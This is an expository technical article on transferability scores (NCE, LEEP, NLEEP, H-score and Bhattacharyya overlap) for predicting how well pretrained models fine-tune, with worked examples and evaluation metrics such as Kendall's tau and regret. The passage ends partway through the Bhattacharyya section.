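# Transferability scores: predicting fine-tuning success from a pretrained model's frozen features

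## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and what a transferability score predicts

A transferability score is a number that predicts, before any fine-tuning, how well a pretrained model will perform on a new task after fine-tuning. People use these scores mainly to choose among models. Public repositories hold thousands of pretrained networks, and someone with a new task and a modest number of labelled examples (such as scans with diagnoses) is usually better off adapting one of them than training a new network. Fine-tuning them all to find the best one would be slow, so a transferability score is meant to replace most of those trials with a short calculation.

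Pretraining is the first round of training. It takes a lot of compute and uses a large dataset that may have little to do with the model's eventual use. The source task is what the model learns to do in that round, and the target task is the new one. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a typical benefit of pretraining. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, reaches 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) if it starts from random weights, and 98% if it is first pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without using its labels.

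Choosing a pretrained model is hard because none is best on every task. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, fine-tuned 23 candidates on 14 three-dimensional medical imaging tasks, and none ranked in the top three on every task. On the seven tasks with complete logs, fine-tuning all 23 took 1,820 hours of computing. Running all 23 over the data once and fine-tuning only a shortlist of three took 258 hours, not counting the time to compute the scores.

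### Encoder, features and head

A classification network consists of an encoder and a head. The encoder holds nearly all the weights and turns an input into a vector of numbers, often one or two thousand of them, called features. The head is the small last layer that turns features into a prediction. Kumar and colleagues write the model as f(x) = v·g_B(x), where B is the encoder's weights, g_B(x) is the features of input x, and v is the head's weights. With several classes, the head has one v per class. A user who moves to a new task normally replaces the head with an untrained one, because the old head's outputs stand for the source classes.

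Linear probing and full fine-tuning are two common ways to train from there. A linear probe holds B at its pretrained value and trains only v. Because the features are frozen, the user can compute them once, store them, and fit a linear or logistic regression on them. Full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained B but updates both B and v by gradient descent, so the features change during training.

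A linear probe can only reweight what the encoder already extracts, so people use it to judge the quality of features. For the same reason, it falls short on specialised material such as fine-grained tumour outlines, where the encoder itself often has to change, according to the survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025). The gain from full fine-tuning varies a good deal. Kumar and colleagues measured averages of 85% for full fine-tuning and 83% for linear probes over ten datasets, with test examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Renggli, Pinto and colleagues (2020) warn in *Which Model to Transfer?* that the gap can be rather large.

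Nearly all transferability scores use a frozen model's features or outputs, but most users want to predict the results of full fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights.

### The prediction problem

*LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal statement of the problem. There is a candidate pool of M pretrained models and a target dataset of n labelled examples. Let T_m be the performance of model m after fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. The order of the models by T is the reference ranking. A method must give each model a score S_m, ideally without fine-tuning it, such that S_i > S_j whenever T_i > T_j. This condition constrains only the order of the scores, not their scale, so a score of −0.6 need not mean anything by itself.

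LEEP, H-score, Bhattacharyya overlap, TransRate, LogME and kernel-target alignment are different ways to compute S_m. Most need a single pass of the target data through each candidate model. This takes much less compute than fine-tuning, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and *ModelLens* (2026) points out that even one pass per model becomes infeasible with tens of thousands of models.

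Any method for choosing a pretrained model also has to improve on two simple baselines, both of which Renggli and colleagues examined. The first ignores the target data and always picks the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy. The second trains a linear probe on each candidate's frozen features and picks the model whose probe is most accurate. Probe accuracy is itself a transferability score in the sense used here, but it is slower to compute than most because it requires some training.

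Researchers testing a score have to build the reference ranking, which users never see, and this takes most of the computing time. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025; SITE methods need no access to the source data) describes the standard recipe: fine-tune each model under four learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, keep the setting that does best on validation data, and record its test accuracy. Each entry in the ranking therefore takes 20 training runs. Renggli and colleagues trained 8,740 models to rank 46 candidates on 19 tasks, partly because they repeated each run five times and took the median. Without repeats, two models a few tenths of a point apart may swap places by chance, which makes a score look better or worse than it is.

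### Which model, or which task

The problem as stated fixes the task and varies the model. Researchers also fix the model and ask which of many tasks it will do best on. Both problems are called transferability, and a score can work well for one and badly for the other.

In *LEEP*, Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) tested their score across target tasks and then across pretrained models. They took one network pretrained on ImageNet and another pretrained on CIFAR-10, and built 200 target tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes at random from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each network, the correlation between LEEP and accuracy across the 200 tasks was at least 0.94, whether they retrained only the head or fine-tuned the whole network. They then scored nine ImageNet models on a single task, the full CIFAR-100. LEEP tracked accuracy well when they retrained only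 the heads, but after full fine-tuning, neither LEEP nor the alternatives they tried predicted it well.

Much of the difference probably comes from the number of classes. Random guessing is right half the time with two classes and 1% of the time with a hundred, so tasks with fewer classes tend to be easier for any model. LEEP values also tend to fall as the number of classes rises. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) tested this with a score based only on the number of classes. They built 100 tasks with varying numbers of classes from each of four datasets and measured each score's agreement with the true order on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect). The class-count score averaged 0.87, LEEP 0.88 and LogME −0.78. When every task drawn from a dataset had the same number of classes, LEEP dropped to 0.42 and LogME rose to 0.46.

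So a high correlation across tasks is weak evidence that a score can pick a model, and success at picking models is weak evidence that it can compare tasks. A score that picks models well may still fail to forecast which tasks will show large gains when a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, because that forecast compares tasks with the models held fixed.

### Pearson correlation, Kendall's tau and regret

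The early papers compared scores with accuracies by Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(S_m − S̄)(T_m − T̄) / √( Σ(S_m − S̄)² · Σ(T_m − T̄)² )

where S̄ and T̄ are the averages over the pool. It equals 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Take four models with accuracies of 86, 87, 88 and 89% and scores of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The order is perfect, yet r is only 0.79, because the last score is far out of proportion. For somebody who just wants the best model this is the wrong complaint, and later work mostly moved to measures of rank.

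Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models. A pair is concordant if the score and the fine-tuned performance put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

which runs from −1 to 1. You and colleagues give a convenient reading: if one model has the higher score, the chance that it is also the better model is (τ + 1)/2.

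Suppose four models, W, X, Y and Z, rank in that order from best to worst after fine-tuning, which gives six pairs to compare. A score that swaps two neighbours but otherwise ranks the models correctly has five concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. This value is the same whether the score swaps W and X, which leads the user to pick the second-best model, or Y and Z, which doesn't affect the user's choice.

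Weighted Kendall's tau corrects for this by giving each pair a weight. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, recommends adding up 1/rank for the two members. In the example the models carry 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which sum to 2.083. Each model occurs in three pairs, so the total weight over all pairs is 6.25. A swap moves its pair's weight from the concordant side to the discordant side and thus costs twice that weight:

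- W and X swapped: the pair weighs 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and weighted tau is (6.25 − 3)/6.25 = 0.52.
- Y and Z swapped: the pair weighs 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583, and weighted tau is (6.25 − 1.167)/6.25 = 0.81.

Vigna adds the two weights because multiplying them would give a swap between the first and last items almost no effect. He chose 1/rank because a steeper decline would give the lower ranks of long lists almost no influence.

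Two details can cause errors when recomputing published values. The ranks may come from the score or from the reference, and SciPy's *weightedtau*, a common implementation, averages the results from both by default. The choice makes no difference for a swap of two neighbours. The formula that Singh and colleagues print divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. With four models, this would give a perfect ranking a value of 6.25/6 = 1.04, above the supposed maximum, so the formula should divide by total weight, as in Vigna.

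Both versions of tau ignore how far apart the models are in accuracy. If W reaches 90.0% and X 89.9%, swapping them loses a tenth of a point. If X reaches 80%, the swap loses ten points, but weighted tau is 0.52 in both cases. Regret measures this loss directly. Renggli and colleagues define it for a user who can fine-tune only a fixed number of candidates, as the best fine-tuned accuracy in the whole pool minus the best among the candidates chosen. They also use relative regret, which divides the loss by the error rate of the chosen model. Ending at 90% where 95% was possible gives a relative regret of 0.5, and ending at 50% where 55% was possible gives 0.1. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy did poorly by this measure, with relative regret above 25% on 30% of the datasets in two of their model pools.

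A transferability score can have higher rank agreement than another and still have higher regret. Tang and colleagues combined the same feature statistics in two ways to shortlist three of their 23 models on four segmentation tasks. The combination with the higher Kendall's tau (0.48 against 0.43) also had the higher average regret, at 1.23 points against 0.16 in Dice, a percentage measure of overlap between the predicted and true outlines. In one comparison in *LEAD* (2025), an older score called PACTran had a tau of only 0.46, but its first choice still matched the best accuracy in the pool.

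Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, counted how often such conflicts occur in the related problem of choosing a vision-language model from a text description of the task, with no fine-tuning. They compared six selection methods in pairs on 22 tasks. In 43.1% of the comparisons, the method with the higher Kendall's tau among the top five models had picked the worse model. However, average regret over a handful of tasks can depend on a few lucky picks, because each task yields only one choice, whereas tau uses every pair of models. A test is therefore more informative if it reports both measures.

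### Two encoders for the same four inputs

A small example lets us compute the scores by hand and compare them. Four inputs have the labels +1, +1, −1 and −1, and two encoders each turn every input into two features.

| Input | Label | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (1.24, 3) | (4.2, 1) |
| 2 | +1 | (0.68, −3) | (0.6, −1) |
| 3 | −1 | (−1.24, 3) | (−4.2, 1) |
| 4 | −1 | (−0.68, −3) | (−0.6, −1) |

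In both encoders, each feature averages zero, the two features are uncorrelated, and only the first is related to the label. The second is positive for one input of each class and negative for the other. The best linear head therefore puts all its weight on the first feature.

For encoder A, that weight is 0.96, the predictions are 1.19, 0.65, −1.19 and −0.65, and the mean squared error is 0.078. For encoder B, the weight is 0.27, the predictions are 1.12, 0.16, −1.12 and −0.16, and the error is 0.36. Both heads get every sign right, but A's predictions are much closer to the labels overall.

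The encoders also differ in how much their features vary. In A the first feature has variance 1 and the distracting one has variance 9. In B these are reversed, so the feature that carries the label varies more. Encoder B therefore reaches its fit with a much smaller weight, which helps if the training method penalises large weights. Gradient descent on the squared error also learns the useful weight nine times as fast in B as in A, because its rate along each feature is proportional to that feature's variance. Encoder A allows a better fit but B's is easier to reach, so it is unclear which a transferability score should rank first.

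## Scores built from the source classifier's labels: NCE, LEEP and NLEEP

The earliest scores covered here compare two labels for each input, one from the source task and one from the target task, without using features. They measure how well the source label predicts the target label. For example, if every picture that a network labels "tabby" or "Siamese" is labeled "cat" in the target task, the network's label is enough to determine the target label for those pictures, and one would expect the network to transfer well.

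### Negative conditional entropy

Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, worked this out for two tasks that share the same inputs, such as face photographs that carry both a person's name and attributes like "smiling". Input i has the source label z_i and the target label y_i. Counting how often each pair of labels occurs, and dividing by the number of inputs, gives the joint frequencies P̂(y, z). The conditional entropy is

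H(Y|Z) = −Σ P̂(y, z) · log( P̂(y, z) / P̂(z) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels and P̂(z) is the share of inputs with source label z. This is the average uncertainty about the target label that remains once one knows the source label. It equals 0 if each source label always goes with the same target label, and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if each source label splits evenly between two target labels. Negative conditional entropy, or NCE, is −H(Y|Z), so a higher value means easier transfer.

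Tran and colleagues also proved a link to the accuracy of a retrained head. One crude way to build a target classifier is to take the source model's probabilities for the source labels and translate them through the table of frequencies P̂(y|z). The best head on the frozen encoder must do at least as well on the training examples, provided that the crude classifier is among the heads allowed. It follows that

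log-likelihood of the best new head ≥ log-likelihood of the source model on its own task − H(Y|Z)

where log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and 0 is perfect. For a fixed source model the first term on the right is a constant, so H(Y|Z) is all one needs to compare target tasks. Between source models that term varies, and NCE alone leaves it out.

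Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on one attribute, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier for each of the other attributes. They used 40 attributes of faces, 85 of animals and 312 of birds. Conditional entropy correlated with test error for every source attribute they showed. They then used a face recognition network as the source. For the attribute "male", the conditional entropy was 0.017, and the transferred network reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on that attribute alone. For "mouth open", the conditional entropy was 0.551, and the transferred network reached 90.1%, compared with 94.3% for the network trained on that attribute alone.

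Some of this correlation may have little to do with transfer. H(Y|Z) cannot exceed H(Y), the entropy of the target labels, which is small for a rare attribute such as baldness. A classifier that always predicts "not bald" also makes few errors. Tran and colleagues found that H(Y) alone correlated with the error of networks trained from scratch on each attribute. They offered H(Y) as an estimate of task difficulty that takes little computation, but their result also means that NCE could correlate with error simply because both depend on how rare each attribute is.

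### LEEP in three steps

Someone with a new dataset usually has a source model but no source labels for the new inputs. They can compute NCE from the source label the model considers most probable for each input. Nguyen and colleagues designed LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) to use the model's probabilities for all source labels instead.

1. Run every target input x_i through the source model, including its original head. Write θ(x_i)_z for the probability it gives to source label z. The labels need not make sense for the input: an ImageNet model will spread its probability over dog breeds and furniture even for a chest scan.
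2. Build a table relating target labels to source labels. The joint entry P̂(y, z) is the sum of θ(x_i)_z over the inputs with target label y, divided by n. Dividing by P̂(z), the sum of these entries over all y, gives the conditional P̂(y|z).
3. Use the table as a classifier, p(y|x) = Σ_z P̂(y|z) · θ(x)_z, and average its log-likelihood over the same data: LEEP = (1/n) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i).

Suppose a source model has two labels, and four inputs have the target labels a, a, b and b.

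| Input | Target label | Probability of source label 1 | Probability of source label 2 | p(correct target label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 4 | b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

The joint entries for source label 1 are P̂(a, 1) = (0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4 and P̂(b, 1) = (0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.1, so P̂(a|1) = 0.8 and P̂(b|1) = 0.2. By symmetry P̂(a|2) = 0.2 and P̂(b|2) = 0.8. For input 1 the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Averaging the logarithms of the last column gives LEEP = −0.39. A source model with the same output for every input would get −0.69, which is −H(Y) for two equally common labels.

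NCE for the same data is 0, the highest possible value, because the most probable source labels are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which match the target labels. NCE would still be 0 if the probabilities of source label 1 were 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, but LEEP would fall to −0.69 because such outputs carry almost no information.

### What bounds LEEP from above and below

The classifier in step 3 uses only the frozen model's outputs, so it is one possible new head. The best retrained head therefore has a training log-likelihood at least as high as LEEP. This bound holds only if the allowed heads include this classifier, which a linear head generally cannot reproduce. Nguyen and colleagues add the step 3 classifier to the allowed set in their theory but not in their experiments.

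The bound is also often too loose to be useful. In the example, a linear head could separate a from b perfectly, and with large enough weights its log-likelihood would get arbitrarily close to 0. The same happens whenever a linear head can fit all the training labels, which is common with a few hundred examples and a thousand or more features.

The lower bound printed in the paper is wrong. It reads

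LEEP ≥ NCE + (1/n) Σ_i log θ(x_i)_{z_i}

where z_i is now the most probable source label for input i. In the example NCE is 0 and the second term is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.7, or −0.23. The inequality would require −0.39 ≥ −0.23.

The error comes at the end of the proof, in the paper's Appendix A. The proof starts from the sum over source labels inside LEEP's logarithm and keeps only the term for z_i. That is sound, because the dropped terms cannot be negative, and it gives the true form of the inequality:

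LEEP ≥ (1/n) Σ_i log P̂(y_i|z_i) + (1/n) Σ_i log θ(x_i)_{z_i}

Here P̂(y|z) is LEEP's table, which is built from probabilities. The proof then replaces the first term with NCE, citing Tran and colleagues, but they use the same symbol for a table built by counting one label per input. With LEEP's table, the first term is log 0.8 = −0.22, the right-hand side is −0.45, and the inequality holds. The substitution can only raise the bound, because the counted table gives the highest possible average of log P̂(y_i|z_i). Tran and colleagues' theorem is unaffected, since the classifier in their proof uses the counted table throughout.

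*PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeats the result in a stronger form, that LEEP is never below NCE. The example disproves this too, because its LEEP is −0.39 and its NCE is 0.

A simpler lower bound does hold. LEEP is never below minus the conditional entropy computed from its own joint table (−0.50 in the example). This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Conditional entropy cannot exceed H(Y), so LEEP always lies between −H(Y) and 0. The paper's experiments are unaffected because they use LEEP itself, not the bounds.

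### The original experiments

In the test on 200 CIFAR-100 tasks mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet18 as the ImageNet model and a smaller ResNet20 as the CIFAR-10 model. They also built small tasks with five classes and 50 images per class. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each score with test accuracy.

| Target tasks | Source task | LEEP, new head only | NCE, new head only | LEEP, full fine-tuning | NCE, full fine-tuning |
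|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–100 classes, all images | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 2–100 classes, all images | ImageNet | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| 5 classes, 50 images each | CIFAR-10 | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.396 | 0.401 |
| 5 classes, 50 images each | ImageNet | 0.798 | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.584 |

LEEP and NCE performed almost equally well on the large tasks, so the extra information in LEEP's probabilities made practically no difference. It helped on the small tasks with the ImageNet model but not with the CIFAR-10 model. Flipping 15% of the labels in the small ImageNet tasks lowered LEEP's correlation to 0.61 for a new head and 0.35 for full fine-tuning. All the large-task runs used a single learning rate, so the accuracies may be lower than they would be with tuning.

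All of these correlations compare tasks for a fixed model. On the large tasks, the number of classes alone could explain most of the agreement, so the five-class tasks are the better test, although they also differ from the large tasks in sample size.

Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, showed that LEEP's correlation with accuracy depends heavily on how accuracy is expressed. They replaced accuracy with relative accuracy, the gain over random guessing divided by the accuracy of random guessing. On tasks with 2 to 100 classes, LEEP's correlation with relative accuracy was −0.95. But relative accuracy has the opposite bias to plain accuracy and favours tasks with many classes. An accuracy of 90% on two classes becomes 0.8, while 60% on a hundred classes becomes 59. So the number of classes seems to explain the −0.95 as much as it explains the original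 0.97.

They also proposed dividing by the entropy of the target labels, which corrects for both the number of classes and their imbalance:

normalised LEEP = 1 + LEEP / H(Y)

The example gives 1 − 0.39/0.69 = 0.44. Ibrahim and colleagues state that this quantity need not stay between 0 and 1, but the bound from Jensen's inequality guarantees that it does. The correction is sensible, but its results were mixed. The correlation with relative accuracy rose to 0.66 for a VGG19 but was still −0.73 for a ResNet50.

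### When source labels are missing, few or irrelevant

NCE and LEEP need a source classifier, which many encoders lack because their pretraining used no labels. The two four-input encoders introduced earlier, A and B, produce only features, so neither score can compare them.

A source head with few labels also limits how high LEEP can go. If the source task has S labels and the target task has C equally common classes, with S smaller than C, LEEP cannot exceed log(S/C). (Each column of the table P̂(y|z) sums to 1, so the largest entries for the C classes sum to at most S.) A CIFAR-10 model scored on all of CIFAR-100 can get no higher than log(10/100) = −2.30, even if its features separate the hundred classes perfectly. An ImageNet model with a thousand labels has no such ceiling. In a pool containing both, LEEP would penalise the CIFAR-10 model for its small head, even though that head is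 discarded before fine-tuning.

A very large number of source labels can inflate the score instead. Suppose the source classifier puts nearly all its probability for each target input on a source label that no other input shares. The table then assigns each of those labels to the one target label it occurred with, and LEEP is close to 0 whatever the target labels are. This is an extreme case of Ding and colleagues' objection that LEEP behaves more like training error than test error because it fits and evaluates its table on the same examples.

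The effect of irrelevant source labels is harder to judge. Nguyen and colleagues expect a source model to give more even probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, which would lower LEEP and correctly indicate a hard transfer. Li, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, object that the probabilities from a classification head are often overconfident. Overconfidence can change LEEP even when the features stay the same. In the example, doubling all the weights of the source head would turn 0.9 into 0.99 and 0.7 into 0.84, and raise LEEP from −0.39 to −0.17, without changing the encoder.

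### NLEEP: clusters in place of source labels

Li and colleagues keep LEEP's table and replace the source head with clusters of the target features. Their score, NLEEP, takes these steps:

1. Compute the features of all target inputs, and reduce their dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. The default keeps enough directions to cover 80% of the variance.
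2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the reduced features, without using the labels. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and weight. The default is five clusters per target class.
3. For each input, compute the probability P(v|x) that it belongs to cluster v, and use it in place of θ(x)_z in LEEP's steps 2 and 3.

NLEEP works for any encoder, and the number of clusters no longer depends on the source task. Li and colleagues also argue that the cluster probabilities are more reliable than those of the source head, because the mixture is fitted to the target data. They mention lower computation as a further advantage, but the saving is small compared with the computation needed to extract the features. On one set of models, LEEP took about 380 billion operations and NLEEP 13 billion, while passing the data through the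 network took about 300,000 billion.

In their own tests, they kept the task fixed and varied the model. They fully fine-tuned three groups of models on four image datasets and computed Kendall's tau for each score, averaged over the datasets.

| Candidate pool | NLEEP | LEEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ResNet-50s with different kinds of pretraining | 0.76 | not applicable | 0.53 |
| 12 ResNet-50s saved at different stages of pretraining | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
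| 13 different architectures | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

NLEEP had its best result on a pool that was easy in one respect, because it included parts of image-generating models that transferred very badly, so accuracy on a flower dataset ranged from 17% to 94%. Among the 13 architectures, which were much closer in accuracy, NLEEP picked the best model on only one of the four datasets. Later comparisons vary widely. Agostinelli and colleagues found NLEEP the best of five scores for choosing an architecture and the worst for choosing a source dataset in image segmentation.

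The PCA step can remove information about the label. In encoder A, the distracting feature holds 90% of the variance, so the default setting would keep it and drop the feature that carries the label. Inputs 1 and 3 would then look identical despite their different labels, as would inputs 2 and 4, and NLEEP would be −0.69, the value for no information, whatever mixture one fits. In encoder B, the feature that carries the label has the larger variance, so PCA keeps it, and any clusters that separate its positive and negative values give B a higher score. NLEEP therefore ranks B above A, although a linear head fits the labels better on A.

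Small samples are a more common problem. Describing the spread of a cluster in d dimensions requires more than d examples, and five clusters per class leave few examples for each. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, drew subsets from medical image collections and found that NLEEP sometimes returned no score because the spread of some clusters was not well defined. Their smallest subset, 5% of a breast ultrasound collection, has about 27 images in two classes, so the default of ten clusters leaves fewer than three images per cluster on average.

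Claßen and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping 90% of the variance and using one cluster per class. Keeping more variance adds dimensions, which should by itself make the problem worse, so the improvement probably came from using fewer clusters. LEEP, which has no mixture to fit, gave the most consistent rankings on small samples. Even so, it ranked one source model either first or fifth on the ultrasound data, depending on the sample of images.

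NLEEP can also rank models badly on a small sample, even when it returns a score. Ding and colleagues computed it from two examples per class, with a minimum of 20 examples in total. Its average Kendall's tau was 0.72 on tasks with over a hundred classes but only 0.08 on tasks with two to nine classes. Using ten examples per class raised the average on tasks with two to nine classes only to 0.15.

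They also tested whether LEEP's way of building the table was the problem, by taking a Bayesian average over many possible tables. With the same clusters, the results hardly changed. A score they computed directly from the features, without clusters, reached at least 0.41 on the tasks with few classes. This suggests that NLEEP loses more information in reducing the features to clusters than in fitting the table.

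## Scores of class separation: H-score, Bhattacharyya overlap and TransRate

Class-separation scores use the features themselves, whereas NCE, LEEP and NLEEP replace them with coarser source labels or clusters. These scores compare how far apart the target classes lie with how widely the examples spread, and they differ mainly in how they measure spread. None needs a source head, so they work for any encoder.

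### The H-score

The H-score dates from 2019 and is one of the oldest transferability scores. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, define it for features f with mean zero as

H(f) = tr( Σ_f⁻¹ Σ_z )

Here Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the features over all examples, and Σ_z is the covariance matrix after replacing each example's features with the average for its class. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ_f is the sum of Σ_z and the average covariance within a class, so the H-score measures the share of the variance that lies between classes. Each independent direction contributes at most 1, and the means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, so the H-score lies between 0 and C − 1.

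In encoder A, the class means are ±0.96 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and the features have variances 1 and 9. The H-score is 0.96²/1 + 0/9 = 0.92. In encoder B, the class means are ±2.4 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and the variances are 9 and 1, so the H-score is 2.4²/9 + 0/1 = 0.64. For any two equally common classes with labels +1 and −1, the H-score is the share of the label's variance that the best linear head explains, which equals 1 minus that head's mean squared error. The errors here are 0.078 for encoder A and 0.36 for encoder B.

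An invertible linear change of the features leaves the H-score unchanged. Replacing f with Mf turns the covariances into MΣ_fMᵀ and MΣ_zMᵀ, and the factors of M cancel inside the trace. This invariance suits a linear probe, which can undo M by changing its weights. The H-score of encoder A would be 0.92 whether its distracting feature had a variance of 9 or 9,000, whereas NLEEP's default PCA step drops A's useful feature. But the H-score doesn't measure anything that makes one encoder easier to train than another, such as the ninefold difference in learning speed between A and B.

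### Maximal correlation and log-loss

Bao and colleagues derived the score from Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation. As *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) explains, this is the highest correlation between any function of one variable and any function of another. In transfer, the function of the input must be a linear combination of the encoder's features, while the function of the label can be anything. The highest correlation is 0.96 for encoder A and 0.80 for encoder B, and the H-scores are the squares of these correlations. With more classes, the H-score sums the squared correlations over several uncorrelated directions.

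The link to classification is an approximation to the log-loss (the negative of the average log-likelihood). Bao and colleagues define a matrix B̃ with one entry for each label y and input x:

B̃(y, x) = P(x, y)/√(P(x)P(y)) − √(P(x)P(y))

Every entry of B̃ is 0 if inputs and labels are independent. If the entries are small, the log-loss of the best head on the features f is approximately a constant plus ½(‖B̃‖² − H(f)), where ‖B̃‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Only H(f) depends on the encoder, so a higher H-score means a lower loss. The same approximation applies to deciding which of two classes a batch of m examples came from. The probability of error falls exponentially as m grows, at a rate proportional to H(f).

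The assumption of small entries is the weak point because it means the input carries little information about the label, whereas a photograph usually determines its label almost completely. Ding and colleagues also object that the H-score is optimal only for squared error, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

The original tests were small. Bao and colleagues computed the H-score at five layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, using 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, and found that log-loss fell almost linearly as the H-score rose. They then used the H-score to rank eight encoders, each trained for a different task on photographs of indoor scenes, and compared these rankings with those from actual transfer training. For tasks whose output is an image, such as depth estimation, they grouped the pixel values into 16 colours and averaged the H-score over pixels.

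For object and scene classification, the H-score and transfer training put the same two encoders on top. Agreeing on these was fairly easy because the pool included the encoder trained on the target task. The two rankings differed further down. For object classification, the H-score ranked the depth encoder third, while transfer training ranked it last. On two of the 3D tasks, the H-score ranked the encoder trained on the target task only third.

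### Too few examples, and the shrinkage remedy

The H-score requires the inverse of Σ_f, which has one row and one column per feature. With 2,048 features and 250 images, Σ_f has no inverse, because 250 examples can vary in at most 249 directions. The original method uses a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions where the data vary. The resulting score is usually meaningless, because a linear head can typically fit any labels exactly when features outnumber examples. The H-score then equals its maximum, C − 1, for every encoder and labelling, and any differences are mostly rounding error.

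Having more examples than features reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the labels are shuffled at random, the H-score still averages (C − 1)·d/(n − 1) for C classes, d linearly independent features and n examples. With a thousand features and two thousand examples, that is about half the maximum, and an encoder with more features scores higher by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues demonstrated the bias on synthetic data with 1,000 features and ten classes. On small samples, the H-score was about 75 times the value they estimated from a million examples.

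Their remedy is to shrink the covariance matrix towards a simpler one:

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ_f + ασI,  H_α(f) = tr( Σ_α⁻¹ (1 − α)Σ_z )

Here σ is the average variance of a feature and I is the identity matrix, so ασI adds the same amount to every feature's variance and makes the matrix invertible. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and a standard formula by Ledoit and Wolf estimates, without using the labels, the value that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. Ibrahim and colleagues multiply Σ_z by the same 1 − α so that the total covariance still splits into between-class and within-class parts.

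With shrinkage, the H-score is no longer invariant. In both example encoders σ is 5, so α = 0.2 multiplies every variance by 0.8 and then adds 1. The score becomes 0.41 for A and 0.56 for B, reversing their order, because the added variance has a much larger effect on A's small useful feature. The published algorithm first rescales every feature to variance 1, which would prevent this reversal at equal α but does not restore the invariance for correlated features.

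Ibrahim and colleagues tested the fix on ImageNet models. For each fine-tuned result, they drew the training settings at random 100 times. The table gives Pearson correlations with accuracy after training only a new head.

| Items ranked | Images | Original H-score | Shrinkage | Shrinkage and random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, for a VGG19 | 5 classes of CIFAR-100, 50 images each | −0.14 | 0.81 | not reported |
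| 50 tasks, for a ResNet50 | 5 classes of CIFAR-100, 50 images each | 0.03 | 0.87 | not reported |
| 9 models | CIFAR-100, 50 images per class | −0.19 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 9 models | CIFAR-10, 50 images per class | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The near-zero correlations in the first two rows are expected if the original score is close to its maximum of 4 on every task. Shrinkage was enough to rank tasks for a fixed model, but it barely helped to rank models. The nine models had between 1,024 and 4,096 features, so their scores were not comparable until Ibrahim and colleagues multiplied each model's features by a random matrix to reduce their number to 128. They did not report results for this projection without shrinkage, so it is unclear how much each step contributed. On CIFAR-100, the part of the original score that is due to chance would have fallen to about 3% of the maximum with the projection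 alone.

On small graph networks with 512 features and 1,000 examples, the original H-score already had correlations of 0.35 to 0.82 across six source models, and the new version had 0.44 to 0.81. The smaller gain fits the diagnosis, since examples outnumbered features in this test.

### Overlap between classes: the Gaussian Bhattacharyya score

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap of two distributions p and q directly:

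BC(p, q) = ∫ √( p(x) q(x) ) dx

It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, describe each target class by a Gaussian with the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. The integral then has an exact solution, BC = exp(−D), with

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln( |Σ| / √(|Σ₁||Σ₂|) )

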